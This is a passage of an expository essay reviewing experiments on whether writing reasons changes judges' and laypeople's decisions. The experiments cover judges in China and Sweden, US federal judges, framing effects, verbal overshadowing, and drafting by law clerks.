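Writing reasons could also favour one verdict only because it is easier to put into words. A judge who orders full payment can cite the rule and the amount of the loss in a sentence. A judge who wants to spare the rider has to explain why his poverty and his wife's labour should reduce what an injured man receives. That is harder to put in legal terms, even if it is fair, so the judge may give up on a good verdict.

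Liu sometimes counts the more lenient result as the more cautious one. In one experiment, judges considered the case of a businessman who was kidnapped with his nephew and killed an innocent person to save them both. Judges who read arguments that included a technical term for his defence acquitted him more often (24 of 43, or 56%) than judges who read the arguments in plain language (12 of 39, or 31%). Liu considers acquittal the more cautious decision because the killing saved two lives, but a critic could easily argue that conviction was more cautious.

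Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four experiments around this conflict between a rule and a fair result. They preregistered their plans before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to suit the results. They point out that earlier researchers had studied whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it makes them less willing to depart from a formal rule when following it seems unfair. Liu's motorcycle case involves a similar conflict, but everyone in it gave reasons, so it tests the effect of writing them before or after deciding, not the effect of having to write them.

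Katz and Zamir also designed their experiments to test whether giving reasons changes how one decision affects the next. If a court bends a rule for a sympathetic party, a later judge might follow that precedent in an easy case, where the rule and fairness agree. Applying the rule in an easy case might likewise make a later judge less willing to bend it in a hard one. These effects bear on which verdicts are better, because a departure from the rule that is fair to the motorcyclist could do harm if other judges extend it to people who can afford to pay.

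### An irrelevant bribe and a relevant conviction

Researchers can avoid some of this argument by adding a plainly irrelevant fact and checking whether it changes the result. Liu did this with 145 more Zhejiang judges in September 2016. In the case they read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle with her handbag, which held 80,360 yuan. She chased them and knocked them down, killing one. The judges had to either acquit her on the grounds of legitimate self-defence or convict her of manslaughter for going too far. Half of them also read that she was an official who had solicited the money as a bribe that day, and that she would be tried separately for the bribery.

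Liu again divided the judges by procedure. Some decided at once, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before deciding. The judges also sentenced a waiter who had stolen from his co-workers after going three months without pay. In half the copies of this case, the waiter had recently left prison after an earlier theft. Chinese law tells judges to punish repeat offenders more heavily, so this fact should have lengthened the sentence. Liu included the theft case to check whether writing reasons removes only the influence of irrelevant facts. The average sentences, in years, were as follows:

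| Procedure | Robbery victim, no bribe mentioned | Robbery victim, bribe mentioned | Thief, no earlier theft mentioned | Thief with earlier theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 3.20 | 4.25 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Among the judges who decided at once, the bribe nearly tripled the average sentence. Among those who wrote first, it added only about four months, a difference small enough to be chance. But this doesn't yet show that writing reduced the bias. For that, the gap has to be reliably smaller in one group than in the other. The difference between the two gaps, called the interaction, is

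(2.04 − 0.74) − (0.96 − 0.62) = 0.96 years.

The standard error of this estimate is 0.53 years, so the true value could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about two years. If writing had no effect on the bias, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so Liu calls the result marginally significant. The four groups had 97 judges in total, but even if the real effect were as large as the one Liu saw, an experiment would need about 230 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold.

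The effect is also harder to see in the choice between conviction and acquittal. When judges decided at once, 71% of those who knew about the bribe convicted the woman, compared with 56% of the others. When judges wrote reasons first, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap disappeared. None of these differences is statistically reliable, however. After the one-minute wait, the figures were 62% and 48%, a gap about as large as with no wait, which Liu admits is a puzzle.

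On sentences, however, waiting did about as well as writing. The judges who had to wait spent an average of 284 seconds on the case before deciding, against 322 for those who wrote and 206 for those who decided at once. Liu infers that writing works by making judges deliberate. If so, a judge who rereads the file and thinks again might get much of the benefit without drafting anything, as Baker's explanation of "won't write" would suggest. But each group had only about 20 judges, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of writing over waiting.

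The writing task in the bribery case was also very different from drafting an opinion. Before the judges chose a verdict, Liu asked them which facts and legal reasons might justify an acquittal, and then which might justify a conviction. An appeal judge assigned an opinion usually starts with a result and looks for the best way to support it. So even if writing did reduce the bias, it may have done so because the judges listed the arguments against each verdict, which a judge drafting an ordinary opinion can leave out.

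In the theft case, Liu asked the judges for something closer to an opinion, an explanation of why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. The earlier theft added about a year to the sentence with or without writing, as Liu had predicted. He concludes that writing reduces the influence of irrelevant facts but doesn't change the influence of relevant ones. But he changed the writing task along with the type of fact, so we can't tell whether one-sided reasons would have reduced the effect of the bribe. The estimate is also so imprecise that writing could have nearly erased the effect of the earlier theft, or nearly doubled it, without Liu detecting the change.

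The theft results also cover only 36 judges who wrote reasons, compared with 49 who decided at once and 46 who waited. If the software divided the 145 judges evenly, about a quarter of those assigned to write are missing. Some may have quit when they saw the page asking for reasons. Those who stayed might then have been more patient or conscientious than the judges in the other groups, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

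In Liu's bribery case, average confidence was 72% among judges who decided at once and 64% among those who wrote first. In the theft case, it was 70% among those who decided at once and 76% among those who wrote first. Liu's explanation is that only the bribery case set emotion against reason. But what the judges wrote may explain the figures better. People who have just listed the arguments on both sides have good reason to feel less sure, while people who have just defended their own choice may feel surer of it. The verdict-first judges in the motorcycle case had also just defended their choice, and they too were more confident than the other group.

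Liu published the bribery experiment two years later in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018). The abstract describes judges who wrote first as "significantly less affected" by the irrelevant fact. The dissertation's summary uses the same words, although the interaction reported there was only marginally significant. The 2018 abstract still includes the comparison with a forced pause and adds a new third study on judges who delegate the writing. It doesn't mention the theft or motorcycle cases.

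In the dissertation, Liu says that other researchers should repeat and refine the experiments before anyone draws conclusions for policy. All his judges came from one province and were attending training courses, and they spent a few minutes on cases that fit on a page. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. The judges had no long record to search for a forgotten fact and no line of precedents to work through, so writing was less likely to uncover a mistake than it is in an appeal court. On the other hand, appeal judges have already read briefs and questioned lawyers before they vote, so another few minutes of thought would probably change their minds less often than it changed the minds of people who had just read a short account of a robbery.

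### Reasons for and against in Sweden

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues tested a similar two-sided exercise by post in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018). They wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and reached 738 lay judges through the courts' chief judges. They asked about a witness in an assault trial who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how much this counted against his credibility (not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly). Some first had to give reasons why the conviction would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not.

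Writing made little difference. Among professional judges, 24% of those who simply answered gave the conviction some weight, compared with 21% of those who wrote reasons first. All seven professionals who chose "clearly" or "strongly" were in the group that didn't write. The researchers calculated an 87% probability that writing lowered the weight professionals gave the conviction, and call this weak evidence. Among lay judges, 37% of those who simply answered gave the conviction some weight, compared with 38% of those who wrote first. The probability that writing lowered the weight they gave it was only 38%.

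There was little bias to remove, since about three quarters of the professional judges ignored the conviction anyway. Zenker and colleagues also avoid saying what the right answer was. They expected careful judges to give the conviction less weight, and would have counted a lower average among the writers as a reduction in bias. But someone who has served time for arms trafficking might be a less trustworthy witness. If so, a judge who changed from "somewhat" to "not at all" after writing would have made a mistake.

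Having to write reasons also seems to have put some judges off. The results include only 96 professionals who had to give reasons, compared with 143 who did not have to. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the reasons, and they suspect that the busiest judges were the least likely to reply. As in Liu's theft case, the judges who wrote reasons may differ from the others in other ways.

### A war-crimes appeal and the reasons judges left out

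Liu and the Swedish team asked whether writing changes the verdict. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) shows how far judges' written reasons can differ from the actual grounds for their decisions. In the experiment, 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal closely based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They had briefs from both sides, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and a precedent. Researchers have since given the same case to a GPT model.

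In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant was a general who had supplied an allied army in Bosnia while knowing that it was killing civilians. He had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, and the only legal question was whether that mattered. About half the judges received a precedent that said such "specific direction" was unnecessary, while the others received one that seemed to require it, though only in a passage on a different issue. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the general's background and attitude. Some judges read about Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These differences were legally irrelevant to the general's guilt.

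Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors surveyed for the study had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, the statute and the consequences for military aid. According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges did not mention what kind of man the defendant was.

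The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces the judges' reasons word for word, and they show that the same precedent could be used for either result. One judge with the precedent that favoured the defence wrote that it "directs that the answer be yes" and acquitted Horvat. Another upheld his conviction and dismissed the same passage as "merely dicta", meaning remarks that a court did not need to make to decide its case. Posner thinks a judge can write a "respectable opinion" for either side of a hard case, and both of these might pass as one. A third judge, who also upheld Horvat's conviction, came closest to commenting on character by dismissing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

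In three decisions, the computer recorded a vote to overturn the conviction, but the judge's reasons support upholding it. One judge's reasons begin, "I would affirm." Spamann and Klöhn think the judges entered these votes by mistake, which is much more likely than that they deliberately voted against their own reasons. The mistakes matter because the experiment was small. According to the appendix, 7 of the 17 judges with Horvat's case upheld the conviction, and a 45-point gap implies that 13 of the 15 with Vuković's did. Correcting the three votes changes these numbers to 9 of 17 and 14 of 15, and reduces the gap to about 40 points. Two other votes for Horvat came from a judge who reported not having had time to form a judgment and a judge who gave no reasons. Leaving them out as well reduces the gap to roughly 33 points, or about five judges.

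The judges knew from the invitation letter that they would have to give reasons. If the defendant did affect their decisions, expecting to write a paragraph was not enough to prevent it. But every judge had to give reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the defendant would have mattered more if they hadn't had to. Writing a paragraph at the end of an hour is also a much weaker test of the effect of giving reasons than writing a published opinion that two colleagues must sign.

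The judges weren't necessarily dishonest in leaving the defendant out of their reasons. The experiment shows that the defendant's identity influenced the group, but not which judges would have voted differently for the other general. Those judges may have sincerely believed that the legal arguments persuaded them, just as Judge Marsh might not have realised that an unpaid rent bill years ago made her favour the landlord. Judges can also leave out a good legal ground. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) explains that China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, so a judge who follows one has to justify the result in some other way. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examines how judges justify verdicts that an improper influence produced.

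Later experiments give mixed support to the finding about sympathy. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges in seven countries who decided the same appeal. Judges again treated the likeable general more gently, and the precedent again had little effect. In six of the countries, some judges even received a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. The study is only partly a replication, because the 299 include the American judges from the 2016 experiment.

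In a preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sympathy may affect judges more when the defendant supplied a war criminal and boasts about it than when two drivers have collided, or the 2016 experiment may have overestimated the effect, as small experiments often do.

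*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools on the same appeal. The students' verdicts depended on the precedent and not on which general they were judging, while the reverse was true of the judges. The difference matters to researchers who want larger samples, because law students are much easier to recruit than judges.

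## When writing reasons improves other people's decisions and when it worsens them

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, judges decided the same appeal differently from law students, so results from students and other volunteers may not apply to judges. But psychologists can recruit hundreds of volunteers and give them problems with a known right answer, which makes it easier to tell whether writing reasons improved a decision or only changed it.

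### Two descriptions of the same choice

A framing effect occurs when new wording changes people's choices but not the facts. In the standard example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the gamble. We can see that something has gone wrong without deciding which programme is better.

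Winston Sieck and Frank Yates ran three experiments in 1997 in which some participants wrote out their thinking about framing problems. Oldfather reports that the frame influenced these participants less in all three. Sieck and Yates thought that writing makes people work through the information and so notice what the original wording had hidden.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, question that result. They point out that the participants who wrote justifications had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing, so the delay alone may have weakened the framing effect. Even then, the two versions of the disease problem produced answers 18 percentage points apart. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 365 Princeton students on seven framing problems and asked half of them to give a brief rationale with each choice. Across both groups, 28% of students chose the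 gamble in the disease problem when they read about lives saved, and 68% did when they read about deaths. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the framing effect in any of the seven problems. In one, a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, it made the effect larger.

A sentence or two of rationale is much less than Sieck and Yates asked for, so longer writing might still help. But LeBoeuf and Shafir's second experiment suggests why thinking harder often fails. They gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Of the students who said they enjoyed hard thinking, 79% made the same choice both times, compared with 65% of the others. The first version they read swayed both groups equally. The students who enjoyed hard thinking were more consistent once they had seen both descriptions, but they did not come up with the second description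 themselves.

An appeal judge is better placed than these students, because the two briefs describe the same facts in opposite ways. The judge may therefore escape the framing effect, but in large part because of the opposing lawyers' work.

### Knowing who will read the reasons

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone else. They concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before deciding and don't know their audience's views. People who know those views can simply agree with them, and people who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it.

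Accountability may not help even under good conditions. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) quote the review's warning that a bias will survive extra attention if "no new ways of solving the problem come into awareness." They add that accountability can make a bias worse when one option is easier to justify than the other.

An appeal judge usually starts drafting after she has voted and heard her colleagues vote, so she is already committed and knows what her closest readers think. She still can't be sure how the losing lawyers or later courts will react. But the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe are easier to meet before the judges' conference. At the UK Supreme Court, for example, every justice prepares reasons before the conference without knowing who will write the judgment. If expecting to give reasons improves decisions mainly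 at that stage, comparing votes before and after drafting will miss most of the benefit.

*Reasons or Rationalisations* describes "moral dumbfounding", in which people keep a moral judgment although they can't give reasons for it, typically about a taboo act that harmed nobody. A judge who abandons a result because it "won't write" does the opposite. The difference may come from the job more than from the writing, because a judge has to publish an opinion and can't just say that something is wrong, as a volunteer in a study can.

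### Jam, faces and a prisoner's rope

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The other students' ratings agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement). For the students who wrote reasons, the average correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when students chose college courses. Oldfather notes that Rosalind Tordesillas and Shelly Chaiken later replicated the course experiment with some changes. They concluded that introspection does harm when it draws attention away from the most relevant information.

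Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student may like a different jam. A year earlier, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler had used a task with a right answer. People who described a robber's face after watching a video were worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who had done something else. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. Lane and Schooler (2004) explain in *Skimming the Surface* that people describing a face concentrate on what is easy to put into words, such as the features, and neglect what is harder to describe, such as how the features relate to each other.

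Writing can also make some puzzles harder to solve. Oldfather describes one in which a prisoner's rope is half as long as he needs to climb down from a tower. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he unravelled the rope lengthwise. In some experiments, Schooler and his colleagues interrupted people after two minutes and had them write down their thoughts for a minute and a half. Those people solved fewer of these puzzles than people who didn't have to put their thoughts into words. Writing didn't affect how well people solved problems that called for step-by-step logic.

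The effect on faces has survived a large replication, though it is smaller than it first seemed and depends heavily on timing. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues reported preregistered repeats of the robbery experiment by more than twenty laboratories. When people described the robber 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up, they were 16 percentage points less likely to identify him, compared with about 25 points in the original experiment. When they described him straight after the video, the drop was only 4 points. The replications tested only memory for a face, so they aren't evidence that the results for jam or puzzles would hold up as well.

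Oldfather also relied on unconscious thought theory, which has held up much worse. Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues claimed that people make complex choices, such as which house to buy, better if they take in the information and then think about something else. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the claim with 399 people under conditions chosen to favour it, and found no advantage. They also reviewed earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small studies. These findings remove Oldfather's main reason for thinking that a judge facing a complicated decision might do best to take in the facts and wait for an answer to come to mind. Describing something can still distort a judgment, but that doesn't mean people judge better when they avoid thinking about it.

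### When two stories only look alike

Lawyers reason from precedent by asking whether an earlier case is like the present one in the ways that matter. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) tested whether written justification helps people make such comparisons. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A true analogy has different characters but the same plot. A country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbour, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. A surface lookalike also has a bird and a hunter but a different plot, in which the bird gives away her feathers in return for a promise and is then killed by an arrow that carries them.

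Students read each pair for two minutes and rated how sound the match was, from 1 to 5. Before rating, some spent three minutes writing the reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others wrote down what they remembered of the first story, did a crossword or rated the pair at once. The average ratings in the second experiment, which had 128 students, were as follows:

| Task before rating | True analogy | Surface lookalike | Difference |
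|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Recall the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Write reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The students who wrote reasons rated the true analogies about the same as everyone else did, but they were more easily misled by the lookalikes. Their reasons help explain why. On average, each student mentioned 27 similarities and only 3.5 differences across the eight pairs. Most of the similarities were single events, such as one character attacking another. Students mentioned a shared plot less than once every two pairs, usually in vague terms. In the first experiment, 42% of their claims of a shared plot were about pairs that didn't have one.

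The evidence that writing reasons made the students less discriminating is fairly weak. The first experiment, with 72 students, showed a similar pattern, but it could easily have been due to chance. In the second, the students who wrote reasons gave significantly less weight to a shared plot, but only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

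If judges make the same mistake, writing an opinion could lead them to the wrong precedent. In the boiler case, an earlier dispute about a text message looks very close to the tenant's. A case about a fax might share the more important point, whether the landlord received a lasting record of the complaint. The text-message case is easier to write about, because the similarity can be stated in one sentence. But judges have training that the students lacked. The losing side's lawyer will also have pointed out the differences, and a judge who has to answer that argument can't list only similarities.

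### Reasons for public decisions

US federal agencies must publish reasons for their regulations, and for major ones they must usually estimate the costs and benefits too. Chen and Libgober tested simple versions of both requirements on American adults rather than regulators. Before choosing a policy, some participants explained their view in a few sentences, some did a short cost-benefit calculation, some did both and some did neither.

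In an experiment with 4,679 people, those who did no cost-benefit calculation were about 30 percentage points more likely to support a highway bill when they read that their own party backed it. Writing reasons barely changed this gap, but doing the calculation reduced it by 11 points. Chen and Libgober suggest that partisans can always find a vague but plausible reason for what they already want. People doing the calculation had to put a price on shorter journeys and compare the total with the cost of the roads. This reduced partisanship even among people whose sums made no sense, so perhaps just having to think about the consequences helped.

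The results for the other two biases were more mixed. In a version of the disease problem with 1,975 people, the framing effect was 27 points without written reasons or a calculation, slightly larger with written reasons alone, and 13 points with both. The third experiment asked 1,171 people about subsidised crop insurance that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. People usually ignore such differences in scale. Writing reasons increased the extra support for the larger programme by 10 points, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

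Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, whom Chen and Libgober cite, reduced the influence of party labels in a 2014 experiment by telling people they would have to justify their views. But they also urged people to be even-handed, and that may have caused the reduction.

*Diverging Decisions* (2025) tested written reasons on mock jurors. In the first experiment, 267 people read about a maid who sued her former employer for telling a potential employer that she was suspected of stealing jewellery. The jewellery later turned up in the former employer's house. One group of jurors only chose who should win. Two other groups also wrote about the support for each side, one before choosing and one after. Instead of giving an overall verdict, the fourth group answered four questions: whether the former employer had made a defamatory statement, whether it had injured her, whether he had acted maliciously or recklessly,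 and whether the statement was true. She won only if they answered yes to the first three and no to the last.

Written reasons did not appear to change the verdict, whether jurors gave them before or after it. But with fewer than 70 people per group on average, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. After the researchers adjusted for what jurors thought of the parties and their cases, the odds of a win for the maid were about twelve times as high in the reasons-after group, and about five times as high in the reasons-before group, as in the four-question group. The researchers also wanted to test whether reasons reduce racial bias, so they gave the maid either a typically Black or a typically White name. They found no bias to reduce, perhaps because 44% of the jurors couldn't correctly say what race she was.

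The four questions made a much clearer difference, and the answers suggest why. Only 49% of the jurors who answered them thought the employer had been malicious or reckless, so the maid could not have won more than 49% of their verdicts. Jurors who only chose a winner could overlook a weak point on one question if they found her case convincing as a whole. *Diverging Decisions* raises the concern that the questions were unfair to her, because jurors may not have realised what verdict their answers would lead to. But if the law requires malice or recklessness, a juror who finds neither should rule against her. A judge who has to write a section on each legal requirement may discover a similar gap, which could be one reason some opinions "won't write".

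In the second experiment, groups of jurors listened to a 75-minute version of the trial and deliberated over Zoom. The abstract gives 292 participants, but the final analysis covers 220 people in 49 juries. Of the juries that only had to choose a winner, 5 found for the maid, 9 found for the employer and 8 could not agree. The other 27 juries answered the four questions and gave reasons for each answer, and 25 of them found for the employer. Their jurors were also more confident in the result. But these juries also had separate questions to answer and did not have to be unanimous, so the experiment can't show that the reasons made the difference.

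Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) report in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* that thinking about reasons also makes people follow moral rules more closely. According to Kara-Yakoubian's (2025) summary, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, who judged 48 dilemmas. Participants who had to think about their reasons gave more weight to norms such as not lying than those who relied on intuition. In only one experiment did they also give more weight to consequences. A third group, who thought about their intuitions, didn't show the same effect, and time spent deliberating didn't explain the results. The instructions didn't ask participants to write their reasons down, but the findings fit Liu's motorcycle case, in which judges who wrote reasons first applied the rule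 more often. They also raise the same question of whether following the rule is better.

### Oldfather's rule, a statute and a witness

Oldfather concluded that justifying a decision in writing should improve it when the considerations that matter can be put into words, and may harm it when they can't. The results for faces and logic problems fit this rule better than the framing experiments do. Anyone can write that saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die, but students who read only one version of the problem mostly failed to take this into account. Partisans could easily have written about the costs and benefits of a highway, but simply asking them for reasons made no difference in Chen and Libgober's study. So even when the important point can be put into words, the writer also has to notice it and want to know the answer more than to defend a side.

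It is also hard to tell in advance which considerations can be put into words. In both the hawk story and the missile story, a victim wins peace by giving the attacker what he wanted. That shared plot fits in one sentence, which the students rarely wrote but a good lawyer might. Oldfather notes that experts are less easily led astray, and Sieck and colleagues thought more precise justifications might reduce the problem. Whether writing reasons helps therefore depends on the writer and the instructions as much as on the type of decision.

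Writing should usually help a judge interpret a statute. The statute is already in words, so she can copy out each condition and check it against the facts. If a statute counts a message as "writing" only when the recipient can store it, Judge Marsh will have to say whether the landlord could store the tenant's text message, which she may not have considered before she began the draft. But writing can't settle whether she should follow the literal words or the legislature's purpose when they conflict. Oldfather similarly argues that a judge who believes only the text counts may analyse it better on paper, but someone who rejects that approach will not think the decision has improved.

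Oldfather thinks that writing reasons may worsen a judge's assessment of a witness, because credibility depends on many impressions that are hard to describe. A trial judge who has to explain why she believed a witness may give too much weight to what is easy to report, such as a wrong date, and too little to how the whole account came across. In such cases, Oldfather suggests that the judge list the factors she considered without trying to say how much each one counted.

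That advice protects the judge's overall impression, so it is good only if the impression is accurate. In the experiments on faces, describing a face can do damage because people are good at recognising faces, but a judge may be much worse at recognising a liar. If she trusts a witness because he is confident and well dressed, having to explain herself could improve the decision. Much of the evidence about credibility, such as contradictions, motives and whether the witness could see what happened, is also easy to put into words. The results from the Swedish judges who wrote about a witness's criminal record don't show which effect is stronger, because the judges read about him on paper and couldn't assess his demeanour.

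Appeal judges rarely hear witnesses, so this danger mostly concerns trial courts. But appeal judges constantly compare cases, and the hawk experiment suggests they should be most careful when a precedent is easy to write about because its facts look familiar.

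## Decisions without an opinion, and opinions drafted by clerks or AI

Most federal appeals in the United States end without the kind of opinion that Rubin's judge struggled to write. Wald reports that 74.2% of the appeals courts' decisions on the merits were unpublished in the year to September 1994, ranging from 46.6% on the First Circuit to 86.6% on the Fourth. In recent years the national figure has been above 80%, according to the courts' own statistics. An unpublished decision may contain only a few sentences of explanation and a citation or two. In *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, Milner (2025) surveyed the 42 states that have an appeal court between the trial courts and the highest court, and found that nine let it decide appeals with no writing at all.

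If writing an opinion makes a judge decide more carefully, verdicts issued without a full opinion should be less reliable than they would have been with one. Verdicts should also be less reliable when a law clerk or a language model writes the opinion.

### Appeals that get a few sentences

Wald describes unpublished decisions as the product of a "much-abbreviated decision-making process." A law clerk normally drafts the decision, which almost always affirms the lower court. Wald expected little self-doubt because the writer is explaining a result that is already fixed, in a document that will not bind later courts. Even so, she thought most of the results were probably right.

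Courts began deciding cases without a published opinion to save time. Oldfather notes that the federal appeals courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003. In theory, judges decide cases with an obvious answer quickly and save their effort for the difficult ones. Wald doubted that they still did this. A bar committee applied the D.C. Circuit's own written criteria to its unpublished decisions and questioned 40% of the choices not to publish. Wald had also seen judges agree on an unpublished result to avoid a long public argument about the law, and would-be dissenters accept a result they disliked as long as it set no precedent.

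Comparing the outcomes of published and unpublished decisions can't show whether writing an opinion changes the verdict, because the two groups contain different cases. Suppose judges write full, published opinions in hard appeals and issue short, unpublished decisions in easy ones, and the lower court was wrong in 30% of the hard cases and 4% of the easy ones. Judges who never made a mistake would reverse in 30% of their published decisions and 4% of their unpublished ones, even though writing the opinions had no effect on the outcomes.

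The outcome can also determine whether a case gets a full, published opinion. A judge may set out to affirm in a paragraph, find that she can't, and write a full opinion that reverses instead. Her case then counts as published, so the unpublished group excludes cases like hers, in which drafting changed the verdict.

Researchers could address this problem by using differences between judges. Wald mentions two respected colleagues on the D.C. Circuit, where every judge sat on the same number of cases. One wrote 23 published and 31 unpublished opinions, and the other wrote 34 published and only 3 unpublished. Where a court assigns cases to panels at random, a researcher could compare panels that include judges who tend to write less with panels that don't. Both would get a similar mix of cases, so any reliable difference in outcomes would come from the judges. But judges who write less may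 also differ in their politics or diligence, and the comparison could not separate those effects from the effect of writing.

Evidence from Israel suggests that the time judges spend on a case affects who wins. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments, describes Engel's study with Keren Weinshall Margel of a nearly random reduction in caseload. Judges with fewer cases worked harder on each one, and plaintiffs in civil cases won more often. The extra work included much more than writing, and a higher success rate for plaintiffs isn't necessarily an improvement. In a laboratory experiment that Engel also cites, law students under time pressure were more likely to follow the law straightforwardly, though they were less confident in the result. Liu's judges followed the rule more often when they wrote reasons first. If time pressure and writing reasons can both make people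 more likely to follow the rule, following it is not good evidence of careful thought.

An experimenter can also remove the sorting problem by giving everyone the same case and choosing who has to explain the decision. Katz and Zamir ran experiments in which a formal rule conflicted with a fair result. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, a summary of this research, participants leaned more towards the formal rule, and less towards what seemed equitable, when they justified their decisions in writing. Katz and Zamir point out that many real decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. If judges behave the same way in court, some unexplained verdicts would have come out differently with an opinion, though not necessarily better.

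Deciding without a full opinion still offers some protection against mistakes when several judges vote. Engel cites an experiment by Frans van Dijk, Joep Sonnemans and colleagues in which panels made fewer errors than individual judges, and adding up the votes was enough to produce the improvement. A panel that issues a one-sentence decision may therefore be more accurate than a single judge who writes a long opinion.

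A decision without an opinion may also have reasons behind it. English judges traditionally explained their decisions aloud, often with little preparation, and Milner notes that English appeal judges even deliberated in open court. Oldfather thinks American courts came to rely on writing largely for practical reasons, such as the size of the country and a shortage of trained lawyers. Explaining a decision aloud could provide much of the benefit that Wald attributes to having to answer for an opinion. A judge could also write reasons that nobody else sees. Liu suggests in his dissertation that jurors might do this, and judges could do it in short-route cases, though it would use up some of the time that the short route saves.

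### When a clerk writes the draft

Even when a court publishes a full opinion, the judge whose name is on it may not have written the first draft. Lat (2016) says in *How Should a Judge Be* that a federal appeals judge generally has four law clerks, often recent law graduates. Typically the judge tells a clerk the result and the main grounds for it. The clerk researches the law, checks the record and writes a draft, which the judge edits and sends to the rest of the panel. Oldfather reports that most judges are now more likely to edit a clerk's draft than to write their own. Domnarski (2007), a lawyer who attacks the practice in *The Taciturn Judge*, says that judicial writing is, "with only a few exceptions," not the work of judges.

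Posner argues that a judge who leaves the writing to a clerk loses the connection between unconscious thought and writing. Lat, a former clerk to a federal appeals judge, defends the practice and compares the judge to a chief executive who manages a staff of drafters. On this view, editing can test a draft rigorously, because a judge who comes to it fresh may notice a gap that its author has stopped seeing. She can then send the clerk back to look for a case or rewrite the analysis. She can also use the hours she saves to read the briefs more carefully.

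But an editor sees only the finished argument. Suppose Judge Marsh votes for the tenant in the boiler case and asks her clerk to write the opinion. The clerk finds the earlier decision on text messages, tries three ways around it, and settles on the least bad. Marsh reads two smooth paragraphs explaining why the decision doesn't apply, without knowing how hard they were to write. The difficulty can change the verdict only if the clerk mentions it or Marsh reads the earlier decision herself.

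Clerks may also stop noticing the weaknesses in a result they have been told to defend. Engel cites research by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin showing that lawyers become too convinced by the side they represent. Engel and Andreas Glöckner found a similar bias in another experiment, in which people were randomly assigned to represent one party in a case. A clerk told to affirm is in much the same position, except that no other clerk is drafting the opposing opinion.

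Choosing clerks carefully may not help a judge find the flaws in an opinion. *Does delegation of drafting duties to law clerks result in judgments that show lack of confidence* reviews research on the US Supreme Court and reports that clerks have more influence on justices whose politics they share. Justices also control clerks' political influence by choosing whom to hire. This protects a justice from a clerk who would slip in an unwelcome view, but a clerk who agrees with the justice may be slower to see why an opinion doesn't work.

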